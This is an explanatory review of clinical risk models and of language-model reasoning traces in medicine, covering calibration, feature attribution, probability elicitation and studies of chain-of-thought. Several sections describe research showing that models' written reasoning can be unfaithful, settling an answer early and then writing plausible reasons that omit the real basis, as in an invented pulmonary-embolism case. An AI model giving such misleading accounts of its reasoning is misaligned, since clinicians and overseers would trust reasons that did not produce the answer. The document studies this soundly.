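# Language-model reasoning traces alongside probabilistic models in medicine: what they add and whether they are faithful

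## What do probabilistic models tell a clinician, and what is a reasoning trace?

A clinical prediction model is a formula or algorithm that uses recorded facts, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results, to estimate the probability that a patient has a disease or will have some later outcome. Hospitals use such probabilistic models to inform decisions about surgery, referral and intensive care. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can take a written description of a patient and write a diagnosis with reasons for it. Researchers call the step-by-step text it writes before or with its answer a reasoning trace, or chain of thought.

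A probabilistic model produces a number that anyone with the inputs and the fitted model can recompute, but it does not explain that number in clinical language. A language model gives reasons for its answer, but a clinician cannot tell just from reading them whether they produced the answer.

### From a finding to a probability

Suppose that 10% of the patients who come to a clinic with a certain complaint have a certain disease. That 10% is the pre-test probability. An examination then turns up a finding that occurs in 80% of patients with the disease and 10% of patients without it. The ratio of those two figures, 8, is the finding's likelihood ratio: how much more probable the finding is in people with the disease than in people without it. Bayes' theorem combines the two numbers, most simply in terms of odds, where the odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p):

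post-test odds = pre-test odds × likelihood ratio

The pre-test odds are 0.10 / 0.90, or 0.111. Multiplying by 8 gives post-test odds of 0.889, which convert to a post-test probability, or posterior, of about 47% (0.889 / 1.889). Counting patients gives the same result. Of 1,000 such patients, 100 have the disease, and 80 of them show the finding. Of the 900 without the disease, 90 also show it. That makes 170 patients with the finding, of whom 80 have the disease. The diagnosis is still slightly less likely than not, even though the finding is eight times as common in patients with the disease, because patients without the disease outnumber them nine to one.

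Real tests work the same way. *The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation* (Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh, 2019) gives the example of a blood-sugar cut-off for diabetes that catches 60% of diabetics and wrongly flags 5% of healthy people, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 12. If the pre-test probability is 10%, a positive result raises it to 57%, and a negative result, with a likelihood ratio of 0.42, lowers it to about 5%.

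A clinician with several findings could multiply their likelihood ratios, but only if the findings are independent of each other among the sick and among the healthy, which they rarely are. Fever and a raised white-cell count often reflect the same infection, so multiplying their ratios counts the infection twice. Logistic regression avoids this by estimating all the weights together from past patients. It adds the weighted inputs to get the logarithm of the odds, then converts the total into a probability. Many bedside risk scores are logistic regressions or simplified versions of them. EuroSCORE II, which estimates the risk of death from heart surgery, came from the records of more than 22,000 patients in 43 countries (Magouliotis, Sicouri and colleagues, 2026, *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*).

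Other types of model do not assume that effects add up. A Bayesian network represents diseases and findings as points joined by arrows that never form a loop. Each point has a table of its probabilities given the points that lead into it, and entering one finding updates the probabilities of all the related diseases. Boosted trees combine many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of those before it. This lets them capture interactions, such as when low blood pressure matters mainly in older patients. Neural networks pass the inputs through layers of nonlinear calculations. They suit images, heart tracings and long health records, but usually need the most data.

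### Ranking patients and getting the number right

A model's probabilities can be good or bad in two largely separate ways. One is discrimination, the model's ability to rank patients who have the outcome above those who do not. Suppose a model gives two patients with a disease risks of 30% and 10%, and three healthy patients risks of 20%, 5% and 2%. The sick patient has the higher risk in five of the six possible pairs of a sick and a healthy patient. This share, 5/6 or 0.83, is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). Random guessing scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking scores 1. Some studies report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) as well or instead, which summarizes the trade-off between catching sick patients and flagging healthy ones. Its value also depends on how common the disease is.

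Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model gives each of 200 surgical patients a 10% risk of death and about 20 die, it is well calibrated for that group. If 40 die, the stated risk was half the observed rate. Analysts often summarize calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort predictions into bins, take the gap between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of patients in each bin. If 40 of the 200 patients above die, and 60 die among another 200 with a stated risk of 30%, the gaps are 10 percentage points and zero, and the ECE is 0.05. The Brier score is the average squared difference between each predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. A prediction of 90% adds 0.01 to the total being averaged if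 the event occurs and 0.81 if it does not. The score reflects both calibration and how well the model ranks patients by risk.

A model can have good discrimination but poor calibration. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, which estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. On 894 women it reached an AUROC of 0.91. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would not change the AUROC, because the women would stay in the same order. But surgeons often use a 10% risk as the threshold for more extensive surgery, which amounts to accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each cancer treated. After the division, no woman would reach that threshold, whatever her actual risk. Good discrimination alone therefore cannot show that a model is safe to act on.

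More flexible algorithms have improved predictions from tables of preoperative data less than their reputation suggests. In one comparison on more than 220,000 heart-surgery patients that Magouliotis and colleagues review, boosted trees and random forests reached an AUROC of about 0.83, compared with about 0.82 for EuroSCORE II, and calibration did not improve. Calibration also worsens over time. As surgical results improve and the mix of patients changes, a formula fitted to old records starts to overstate the risk of low-risk patients.

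Even a perfectly calibrated risk of 10% describes a group. One in ten patients with the same recorded values will have the outcome, but the figure cannot identify which one. Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, accept that such a figure carries information about the individual but argue that it cannot provide the certainty a diagnosis often requires.

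### What the number leaves out

A probabilistic model computes with the variables its developers chose. If a patient mentions that a brother died of a torn aorta, or that the pain began while lifting a crate, the model's probability stays the same unless it has a variable for that information. Much of this evidence is in free text, such as referral letters and nursing notes. Developers can turn parts of it into variables, but they have to decide beforehand which parts.

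The other omission is a rationale. Wang, Song and Wang (2026) argue in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* that a risk score that doesn't show what drives it gives a clinician little basis for a targeted response; an alarm for low blood pressure, for example, does not indicate whether to give fluid or reduce the anaesthetic. They also concede that doctors routinely act on opaque readings, such as pulse oximetry, when experience shows that the readings help, so a risk score without a rationale may still be useful.

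The usual remedy is feature attribution, and the dominant method is SHAP. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced it. SHAP gives each input a share of the credit for one prediction, calculated as the average change in the prediction when that input is added to every possible combination of the others. The shares add up to the difference between the patient's result and a baseline. If the average risk is 12% and this patient's is 31%, SHAP might assign 8 points to age, 7 to creatinine (a blood marker of kidney function) and 4 to low blood pressure. Clinicians can easily overinterpret these numbers. When two inputs carry nearly the same information, as creatinine and the filtration rate calculated from it do, the split between them can be arbitrary. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) also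 proved that, for reasonably flexible models, SHAP and similar methods can do no better than random guessing at showing how the output would respond to a change in an input. The 7 points for creatinine therefore do not establish that a higher creatinine would have meant a higher predicted risk, nor would a share of zero establish that the model is insensitive to creatinine. Linear models do not have this problem. For other models, changing the value and running the model again is more reliable. Even a sound attribution is only a list of weights, which a clinician must still turn into an argument about the patient.

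### How a language model writes a trace

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The model writes everything this way, including a diagnosis or a figure such as "20%". Its built-in probabilities are therefore probabilities of tokens. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) stress in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* that turning these into probabilities of disease takes a further step, and that a 20% chance of pneumonia calls for very different care from a 90% chance.

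Early users got traces by asking for them in the prompt. Developers now train "reasoning models" to write a long trace before the final answer. They use reinforcement learning, which strengthens outputs that earn a reward, and the reward often depends on whether the final answer is right. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) describes traces of thousands of tokens, which improve results on some tasks with checkable answers. Other researchers still dispute whether the steps are valid or faithful.

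Write x for the patient's description, z for the trace and y for the answer. The loop produces them in order:

P(z, y | x) = P(z | x) × P(y | x, z)

The last factor shows why the answer can depend on the trace. When the model produces y, its input includes both the patient's description, x, and the trace. Every later step can use an intermediate result in the trace, such as a corrected sodium level, so the model can work through a problem over many passes when it is too long for one pass through the network. But the network may also compute the answer directly from x and give the trace hardly any weight, and rewarding correct answers does not prevent this.

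Experiments have found that models sometimes settle on an answer early in the trace and sometimes do so only as the trace goes on. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, stopped a model after each sentence of its trace and made it answer at once. In Qwen3-4B, a small model, the answer changed in only 32% of queries, and the model wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, trained a small classifier to predict the final answer from the internal activity of two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On exam questions that mostly call for recall, the classifier predicted the answer correctly well before the text revealed a conclusion. On graduate-level science questions, it began near chance and improved as the trace went on, though the contrast was weaker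 in GPT-OSS. Difficulty seems to matter a good deal, so a trace may contribute less to the answer for a textbook presentation than for a confusing case, though neither team worked with patient records.

*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) provides evidence that models use their traces. It measures the probability of the final answer given increasingly long portions of the trace, and in nearly all the models this probability rose towards the end. This is compatible with the finding of Datta and colleagues, who recorded only which answer ranked first, because a diagnosis can rise from 40% to 95% while ranking first throughout. Such changes in probability are the important ones for anyone who wants a probability as well as a diagnosis.

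### Before the answer, after the answer, and out of sight

An explanation that a user requests after the model has answered cannot have helped produce the answer. The model generates it with the answer already in its context, and writes text that fits. The explanation may still accurately report how the model reached the answer, but only a trace written beforehand may be part of the cause.

A model may write a trace before its answer without using the trace to reach that answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses the term "post-hoc reasoning" for cases where the model has already settled on its answer before writing the trace. On some tasks, a simple classifier could predict the answer from the model's internal activity before the first word of the trace.

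Clinicians who use commercial models mostly cannot inspect the reasoning trace. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking*, the visible reasoning of its Claude models is a summary written by a different model, and no setting returns the original. On the newest models, even the summary is hidden unless a developer requests it. OpenAI also hides the reasoning tokens of its hosted models, although developers can request a summary. Its downloadable gpt-oss models do expose the full text, according to OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*. A doctor who reads "the model's reasoning" in a commercial product is therefore often reading another model's summary of the trace. That summary may misrepresent the trace, which may itself misrepresent the model's computation. Datta and colleagues and Boppana and colleagues both used models with downloadable weights, and outside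 researchers cannot run the same experiments on a trace that the provider withholds.

### Faithful, plausible and correct

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) provides the standard terms for judging reasoning traces. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that led to the model's output. Correctness is separate from both, and in medicine it applies to the diagnosis and to the medical claims in the reasoning.

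An invented case shows how a correct diagnosis can come with an unfaithful explanation. A 68-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department short of breath, nine days after a knee replacement. Her left calf is swollen and her pulse is 112. Her family doctor's referral letter ends with "?PE", shorthand for a suspected pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lung. A language model puts the probability of embolism at 70%, and its trace cites the operation, the calf and the pulse. A scan shows the clot. But the model's estimate depended almost entirely on "?PE", without which it would have been 15%. The cited reasons were medically sound and any clinician would have found them convincing, but the explanation was unfaithful because it left out the main basis for the estimate.

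The trace's unfaithfulness made no difference for this woman, but it matters for the next patient, who has the same calf and pulse findings but whose referral letter doesn't end by mentioning a suspected embolism. A colleague who had read the first trace would expect the model to catch this patient's embolism, and the model would miss it. A trace that read "the referring doctor suspects an embolism, so one is likely" would have been faithful, though most clinicians would have found it a weak justification. A faithful trace can also support a wrong answer. A model that really did weigh the operation, the calf and the pulse could give a faithful and persuasive argument for embolism in a patient who turned out to have pneumonia.

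Jacovi and Goldberg regard a plausible but unfaithful explanation as possibly the worst case, because a reader who takes it for the real reasoning will act on it. They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, since anyone who already understood the model would not need one. Physicians who rate a model's rationales are therefore measuring plausibility and medical soundness, not faithfulness. Better decisions by users don't show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would do better with the highlights than without them, but would learn nothing about how the system reached its answers.

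They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, which may vary between models, tasks and even patients. Any explanation shorter than the computation loses something, so a determined critic can always find an input on which it fails. On that scale, the trace in the invented case scores close to zero. Deleting "?PE" from the letter and running the model again would test this.

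## How good are the probabilities that language models give?

A language model can give a probability that its own answer is correct, as when it picks pneumonia from five options and reports 90% confidence. It can also give a probability about a patient, such as a 10% risk of dying in hospital. Researchers evaluate both with AUROC and ECE, so readers can easily mistake good results on one for evidence about the other.

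An exam question has one correct option, and the case description normally contains enough information to identify it. A perfect model would therefore usually give that option a probability of 100%, and a real model's uncertainty comes mostly from gaps in its knowledge or reasoning. A patient's record rarely determines what will happen, so even the best possible model would often have to give a probability such as 10%. Getting that probability right requires knowing how often the outcome occurs among similar patients at that hospital, which exam questions do not test.

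### Four ways of getting a number

The simplest way to get a probability from a language model is to ask for one. The figure it writes out, such as "70%", is called a verbalized probability. This method works with every chatbot, including those whose internals users can't inspect, and the model can write a reasoning trace first. A model may also answer with a word such as "rare" or "common". Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025), in *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, point out that patients interpret such words very differently from one another and from official definitions.

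The second way is to read the answer-token probability. Before the model writes a token, its output layer gives every candidate a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits of the permitted answers, ℓ₁ to ℓ_K, into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_i = exp(ℓ_i / T) / Σ_j exp(ℓ_j / T)

T is a temperature, usually close to 1. If "Yes" has a logit of 2.0 and "No" has 0.6, the probability of "Yes" is 80% at T = 1. At T = 2 it is 67%, because a higher temperature brings the two probabilities closer together. The method requires single-token answers and access to the logits. *From Many to Meaningful* (2026), which screened patients for chronic kidney disease this way, used four models that expose their logits, but many models do not.

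A trace complicates the reading. The answer-token probability is then P(y | x, z), which depends on the particular trace z that the model happened to write, and another run might produce another trace and another figure. Running the model many times and counting the answers gets round this. The share of runs that end in answer y estimates the average over all the traces the model could write:

P(y | x) = Σ_z P(z | x) × P(y | x, z)

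This sampling method works without access to logits, but it requires running the model many times, and its estimates are still coarse. With 20 runs, the estimated probability can change only in steps of five percentage points, which are too large to distinguish a 1% risk from a 3% risk.

The fourth way uses the language model only to turn a patient's description into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the text inside the model. Researchers can then train an ordinary classifier, such as boosted trees, on past patients with known outcomes to predict the outcome from the embedding. The probability comes from this classifier, not from anything the language model writes.

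### Why next-word probability is not disease probability

An answer-token probability of 80% for "Yes" means roughly that the model would write "Yes" in 80 of 100 identical queries, an approximation described in *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025). It does not mean that 80 of 100 such patients have the disease. Language models first learn to predict the next word of existing text, where diseases appear at different rates than in clinics. The patient in a published case report nearly always has something worth reporting, while most people with the same complaint in an emergency department do not.

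*Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models* (2024) used scenarios with simple, known probabilities, such as the roll of two dice, and compared those probabilities with the ones a model assigned to the next token. A model's answers to questions about the dice were a poor guide to the probabilities it used when generating text about them.

Gao and colleagues tested two open models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama3-70B-chat, on data from 660 patients at a large American medical centre. Physicians had reviewed the patients' charts for sepsis (present in 43%), arrhythmia (16%) and congestive heart failure (11%). The researchers converted each patient's vital signs, laboratory results and nursing assessments into a sentence and gave it to the models. They compared verbalized probabilities, answer-token probabilities and probabilities from boosted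 trees trained on the models' embeddings with those from boosted trees trained on the raw values.

The answer-token probabilities had a mean AUROC of 0.50 and the verbalized probabilities 0.51, no better than random guessing. Boosted trees trained on the raw data did best on all three diagnoses. Boosted trees trained on the embeddings came closest and nearly matched them on sepsis, so the embeddings contained useful information about the patients that the models' own probabilities did not reflect.

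The answer-token probabilities also show how calibration figures can mislead. They all fell between 0.323 and 0.337, so the models gave almost every patient a one-in-three chance of every disease. The ECE for sepsis was still only 0.07, slightly better than the boosted trees' 0.09, because sepsis happened to be common in this group. For the two rarer conditions, it was between 0.18 and 0.25. The verbalized probabilities were unstable. When Gao and colleagues added the patient's sex to the description, Llama3's ECE for heart failure fell from 0.77 to 0.01, which no medical fact about sex and heart failure could explain.

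Results on exam questions from the same period look much better. In *Probabilistic Medical Predictions of Large Language Models*, Gu, Desai and colleagues (2024) compared the two kinds of probability in six open models. Four of their five datasets were exam questions, and the fifth asked about facts such as marital status and tobacco use in real clinical notes. They reduced each question to the right option and one wrong option, and asked the models for an answer, a probability and an explanation.

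The answer-token probability had a higher AUROC than the verbalized probability in 29 of the 30 pairings of model and dataset, by up to 8 percentage points. The gap was generally wider in smaller models. The verbalized probabilities were mostly multiples of ten, so many were tied, and some models gave an answer while putting the probability that it was right below 50%. Both kinds of probability clustered near the extremes even when the answer was wrong.

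On American licensing questions, the answer-token probabilities of Llama-3.1-70B reached an AUROC of 0.96. Gao and colleagues got results near 0.50 when they used a closely related Llama model to predict whether a real patient had a disease. The advantage that Gu and colleagues found for answer-token probabilities therefore applies to recognizing correct answers, and Gao and colleagues found no sign of it in predicting disease.

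### Is the answer right?

Newer models still tend to be overconfident about medical questions, though some much more than others. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* found that stated confidence matched accuracy most closely in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which ranked third for accuracy. Gemini 2.5 ranked second for accuracy but fifth for calibration. In OpenAI's GPT-5 series, larger models were better calibrated.

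That pattern did not hold for questions about medical images. Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, tested eight open models with 2 to 38 billion parameters, measuring confidence as the share of 20 sampled answers that agreed. All eight were overconfident. Qwen3-VL-32B, the most accurate, averaged 95% confidence but was right 65% of the time. Larger models were not consistently better calibrated, and asking for a chain of thought helped little or not at all. One weakness of this measure is that a model can make the same mistake every time. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* used it too and found overconfidence even in the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1.

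Prompting has helped only as part of a more elaborate procedure. In *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2025) told LLaVA-Med, a biomedical model, that confident errors would be penalized. Its average expected calibration error (ECE) fell only from 0.44 to 0.42. When they also challenged its answers and had a second language model reassess its confidence, the ECE fell to 0.26, which is still large.

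Platt scaling, a simple statistical correction, does much better. It fits a logistic regression with two parameters to past confidence scores and results, then uses it to convert new scores. In the study by Byun and colleagues, it reduced the ECE of verbalized confidence on open-ended questions from 0.42 to 0.04, averaged over the mid-sized models. But Platt scaling keeps the scores in the same order, so a wrong answer that scored higher than a right one still does, and the AUROC stays the same. To improve the ranking, Byun and colleagues had to add information about whether an answer showed signs of having no basis in the image. This raised the AUROC by about 5 percentage points on average.

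Confidence scores can also have a low ECE and still carry little information, as with Gao and colleagues' sepsis figures. In *Just how sure are you?*, Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to state confidence that matched how often it was right, including when they replaced the image with a black one. On one benchmark, the trained model's ECE was 0.18, worse than the 0.05 of a rival method based on prompting, but its AUROC was 0.93, compared with 0.69 for the rival. The rival's confidence was close to the average accuracy on nearly every question, which produces a low ECE but does little to help a doctor decide which answers to check. On a harder benchmark, where the models were right less than a quarter of the time, no method could separate right answers from wrong ones.

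### Will it happen to this patient?

*MedJev* (Lee, Sha and colleagues, 2026) tests one model on both kinds of question. The model, also called MedJev, has 9 billion parameters. It reads a question and a record and returns an answer-token probability after a single pass, without writing any text. On three sets of exam questions and diagnostic cases, it was right 73% to 80% of the time, with an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.03 and 0.06. On hospital records from MIMIC-IV, a large public database from Boston, it gave patients an average 31% risk of dying in hospital, while 2.6% actually died.

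Its ranking of those patients was excellent, though, as the comparison with boosted trees shows:

| Outcome | Patients with the outcome | AUROC: MedJev | AUROC: boosted trees | ECE: MedJev | ECE: MedJev after recalibration | ECE: boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 2.6% | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Stay longer than 7 days | 22.9% | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
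| Readmission within 30 days | 20.5% | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Admission, predicted at triage | 37.9% | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Admission, predicted 2 hours after arrival | 44.9% | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The difference in AUROC for death could be due to chance, and two features of the study favoured MedJev. Lee and colleagues trained the boosted trees on at most 1,000 patients per outcome, although more than 265,000 admissions were available for the mortality task. A thousand admissions include only about 22 deaths, so a hospital with years of records could expect to train stronger boosted trees. Lee and colleagues also trained MedJev on clinical notes from MIMIC-IV, the source of the test patients. This advantage probably matters less, because Qwen3.5-9B, the general model MedJev is built on, reached an AUROC of 0.90 without that training.

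A general language model can thus rank patients by their risk of death about as well as boosted trees trained on few deaths, a large improvement on 2024, when performance was about chance. It does worse at predicting who will be admitted from the emergency department. Lee and colleagues attribute this to how each hospital operates, which a model trained on local records can learn. Hospitals differ in whom they admit, whereas severe illness looks much the same everywhere.

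Local data also corrects the calibration. Platt scaling adjusts the logarithm of the odds, and in the simplest case it multiplies every patient's odds by the same number. Dividing the odds by 17, for example, would turn a 31% risk into 2.6% and an 80% risk into 19%, without changing anyone's rank. In the study, 50 patients with known outcomes were enough to reduce the ECE for death from 0.29 to about 0.03. Since 50 admissions include only one or two deaths, a correction fitted to them mostly lowers all the estimates. A correction fitted to exam questions did not transfer reliably even to another set of diagnostic questions, so each hospital would have to fit its own for each outcome.

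Models trained for the task also did better in other comparisons. In *TRIAGE* (2026), GPT-5.1 without task-specific training scored 7 AUPRC points below a specialized neural network on one benchmark of repeated patient measurements and 47 points below it on another. *Automatic Cardiac Risk Management Classification using large-context Electronic Patients Health Records* (2026) found that a purpose-built network outperformed general language models at using non-English records to identify patients for cardiovascular risk management.

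Clinicians are an easier standard to meet. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, eight clinicians and eleven language models sorted 30 written cases into three risk classes, and five of the models agreed with the reference at least as well as the clinicians did as a group. But some models put patients two classes away from the correct one, which no clinician did.

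A model may be able to reproduce a risk score and still not apply it. Heston and Hwang (2026), in *Agreement Between a Large Language Model and the Revised Geneva Score*, tested Claude Opus 4.8 on this score, which estimates how likely a pulmonary embolism is by adding points for findings such as a fast pulse or recent surgery. When they listed the findings and asked for weights, without naming the score, the model returned the published points exactly in all 20 attempts. They then asked it to classify all 384 possible combinations of findings as low, intermediate or high probability.

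The model's classifications matched the score 63% of the time when the description listed only the findings that were present, and 42% when it also listed those that were absent. With the longer description, the model classified about a quarter of the patients with high-risk scores as low-risk. About a quarter of all profiles changed class when Heston and Hwang ran the same prompt again. The score can be wrong about who has an embolism, so disagreeing with it is not always an error. But in 2% to 3% of the relevant comparisons, adding a risk factor moved the patient to a lower class, which is impossible under a rule that only adds points. A few lines of code would apply the score without these inconsistencies.

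### Changing the estimate when a result arrives

A test result should change a probability by an amount that depends on the result's likelihood ratio. Clinicians often misjudge this change. HealthITAnalytics' *Large Language Models May Improve Clinician Diagnostic Performance* reported that in 2023 researchers at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center found GPT-4 better than clinicians in some cases at estimating probabilities before and after a test.

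In a more recent and narrower study, *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) tested whether GPT-5's probabilities were consistent with each other. People often judge that two events are more likely to happen together than one of them is to happen at all, which is impossible. The researchers had GPT-5 take on the profiles of 553 participants in an earlier experiment and estimate the chances of Joe Biden and Donald Trump in various states in the 2020 election. GPT-5 still rated some combinations of events as more likely than one of the events, but it never rated a combination as more likely than either event, which people sometimes do. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to almost exactly 100%.

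This is evidence of coherence, not accuracy. A model that puts a patient's chance of dying at 31% and of surviving at 69% is coherent, even if the true risk of death is 2.6%. The experiment also involved no patients or test results, so it is weak evidence about diagnosis. In medicine, *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found near-perfect scores on multiple-choice questions, with errors concentrated in questions about Bayesian reasoning and science that is still changing.

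Evidence from intensive care is less encouraging. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) followed patients over time and gave language models their own previous assessment along with the new data. When the previous assessment changed a model's estimate, it increased the error more often than it reduced it. The models also reacted more strongly to worsening breathing than to an equal improvement. When the researchers kept the current evidence fixed and raised the previous risk estimate from 10% to 90%, the new estimates rose by 26 percentage points.

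Whether 26 points is too much depends on what the earlier figure represents. If it summarises separate evidence that the model no longer has, Bayes' theorem could require a much larger change, since going from 10% to 90% multiplies the odds by 81. If it is only the model's earlier reading of information it still has, the figure should make no difference, because using it would count the same evidence twice. The increase in error suggests that the models often gave their earlier judgement too much weight.

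Models can nonetheless recognize decisive evidence when they get it. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) gave nine models information about a case one turn at a time. By the time there was enough to settle the diagnosis, the probability they assigned to the correct one had risen by 25 to 33 percentage points on average. Much of the problem was that some models submitted a wrong diagnosis too early. When they were shown the rest of the evidence, they ranked the correct diagnosis first in 49% to 78% of those cases.

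Another approach is to update the probabilities outside the language model. *MedClarify* (2026), a system that asks patients follow-up questions, applies Bayes' theorem after every reply because a language model's confidence scores may not follow the evidence. The theorem ensures that the update is calculated correctly, but the posterior can only be as good as the prior and likelihoods used.

### Training for calibrated risk

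A hospital with many past records can train a language model to produce calibrated risks directly. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this in *CURA* with clinical notes from MIMIC-IV. They first trained BioGPT, a small biomedical language model, to predict an outcome such as death within 30 days. They then froze it, trained a group of small classifiers on its embeddings, and averaged the classifiers' predictions.

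CURA adds two penalties to the usual one for wrong predictions. The first applies to individual patients and is heaviest when the model is confident and wrong. The second compares the model's estimate for each patient with the outcomes of the patients whose notes have the most similar embeddings. If 3 of a patient's 20 nearest neighbours died, training pulls the estimate towards 15%. The pull is strongest for borderline patients, whose neighbours had the most mixed outcomes.

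For death within seven days, the Brier score fell from 0.032 to 0.015 and the AUROC rose from 0.85 to 0.89. For death within 30 days, the Brier score fell from 0.064 to 0.038 and the AUROC hardly changed. Part of the improvement may come from correcting a bias introduced earlier in training. Both CURA and the standard version give extra weight to the rarer outcome, which tends to inflate the predicted risk, and the penalty based on neighbours pulls it back towards the observed rate. The main comparison was with two more elaborate methods, not with Platt scaling, so it does not show how much CURA adds to that simpler correction. CURA also did not make up for a weak predictor of death in hospital, where its AUROC was only 0.64.

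CURA learns only from recorded outcomes, because hospitals rarely record reliable explanations to train on. Like MedJev, it returns a probability without written reasons.

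## Does reasoning before answering improve a clinical prediction?

Language models usually do better in mathematics and programming when they write out their steps before answering. On health records, step-by-step prompting often makes the answers worse, and it can make the probabilities unreliable even when the answers are right. Training on past patients can correct most of these problems. There is much less evidence that a trained model predicts better with a reasoning trace than without one.

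### Reading health records step by step

The largest comparison is *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025). It tested 95 language models on 87 tasks based on real clinical text in nine languages, such as classifying a disease, extracting findings from a note or summarizing a document. Each model did every task twice, once prompted to give only the answer and once prompted to work through the problem step by step first.

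Step-by-step prompting lowered the average score of 82 of the 95 models. On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-4o fell from 44.2 to 40.7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 44.8 to 43.3. The largest gain was 2.2 points. The relative loss was about 6% in the strongest fifth of the models and 10% in the weakest fifth. Rewording the prompts did not change the direction of the effect in the four models retested.

Some of these losses are hard to interpret. DeepSeek-R1 lost 2.1 points, but it is a reasoning model that writes a trace whatever the prompt, so its result isn't a comparison between reasoning and no reasoning. Some models also failed to return a valid answer in a sizeable share of cases after reasoning, which lowers their scores but doesn't show that the reasoning was bad. Many of the tasks involve finding information that is already in the text, so they require little reasoning, and a long trace mainly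 adds opportunities for error.

Looking for those errors, Wu and colleagues found that in four models the relative loss grew with the length of the trace, from roughly 5% to 15% in GPT-4o. They compared the two prompts on the same cases, so the trend does not simply reflect longer traces on harder cases, but it doesn't prove that shorter traces would help. Losses were smaller when the trace covered more of the medical concepts in the record. Traces that led to wrong answers contained more numbers, units and laboratory abbreviations.

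They also had OpenAI's o3 check the traces of four models on two diagnosis tasks and one task of predicting death. It found unsupported or medically false claims in 7.7% of GPT-4o's traces and in 23% to 28% of those from the other three. Me-LLaMA-70B, a model trained mainly for medical questions, left out important facts in 88% of its traces, compared with 3% or fewer for the others. A clinical expert reviewed a sample of 200 and agreed with at least 97% of the errors o3 had flagged, but this agreement does not show how many errors o3 missed. One recurring mistake was treating a past illness as a current one.

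Results for newer models are more mixed. *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (2026) tested models on questions that require combining several facts from a health record. Step-by-step reasoning mostly improved performance but slightly reduced it on three-step questions. *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (2026) compared the same Qwen model with its thinking mode on and off. With thinking on, the score rose by 2 to 3 points on two test sets and fell by 3 on another, but all three differences could be due to chance. The model also took 2.3 to 4.3 times as long.

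Untrained reasoning has done badly at predicting what will happen to a patient, which is a different task from reading a record. Shin and Kim (2026), in *GLoC-EHR*, gave Llama-3.3-70B hospital records from MIMIC-IV and asked it to predict death, long stays and readmission. Its mean AUROC was 0.66 when it answered directly and 0.57 when it reasoned first. For death alone, the AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.68. *REACT-LLM* (2025) tested 15 language models on seven clinical prediction tasks, and those with a built-in thinking mode rarely came first. With a single exception, none of the 15 beat the best traditional model on any measure.

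### Why reasoning pushes risks to the extremes

*TRIAGE* offers an explanation for such losses. Its preliminary study used the records of 3,228 intensive-care patients from MIMIC-III, an older version of the same Boston database. Two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-14B, predicted whether each patient would die in hospital, and the researchers took each patient's predicted risk from the probability the model gave the answer token.

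The models' confidence, meaning the probability they gave to the outcome they predicted, was spread between 50% and 100% when they answered immediately but clustered near 100% when they reasoned first. With reasoning, gpt-oss-120b's lowest confidence for any of the 3,228 patients was 99.98%. The researchers call this risk polarization. A hospital could not use such scores to decide which patients to see first, because nearly every predicted risk is close to 0% or 100%.

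The answer-token probability depends on the trace as well as on the patient's record. If the trace concludes that the patient will probably die, the model gives "death" nearly all the probability, even when the record is mixed. The uncertainty is then in which trace the model writes. Suppose a model would conclude "death" in seven of ten runs and "survival" in three. Its confidence in its answer is near 100% in each run, although the average predicted risk of death over the ten runs is about 70%.

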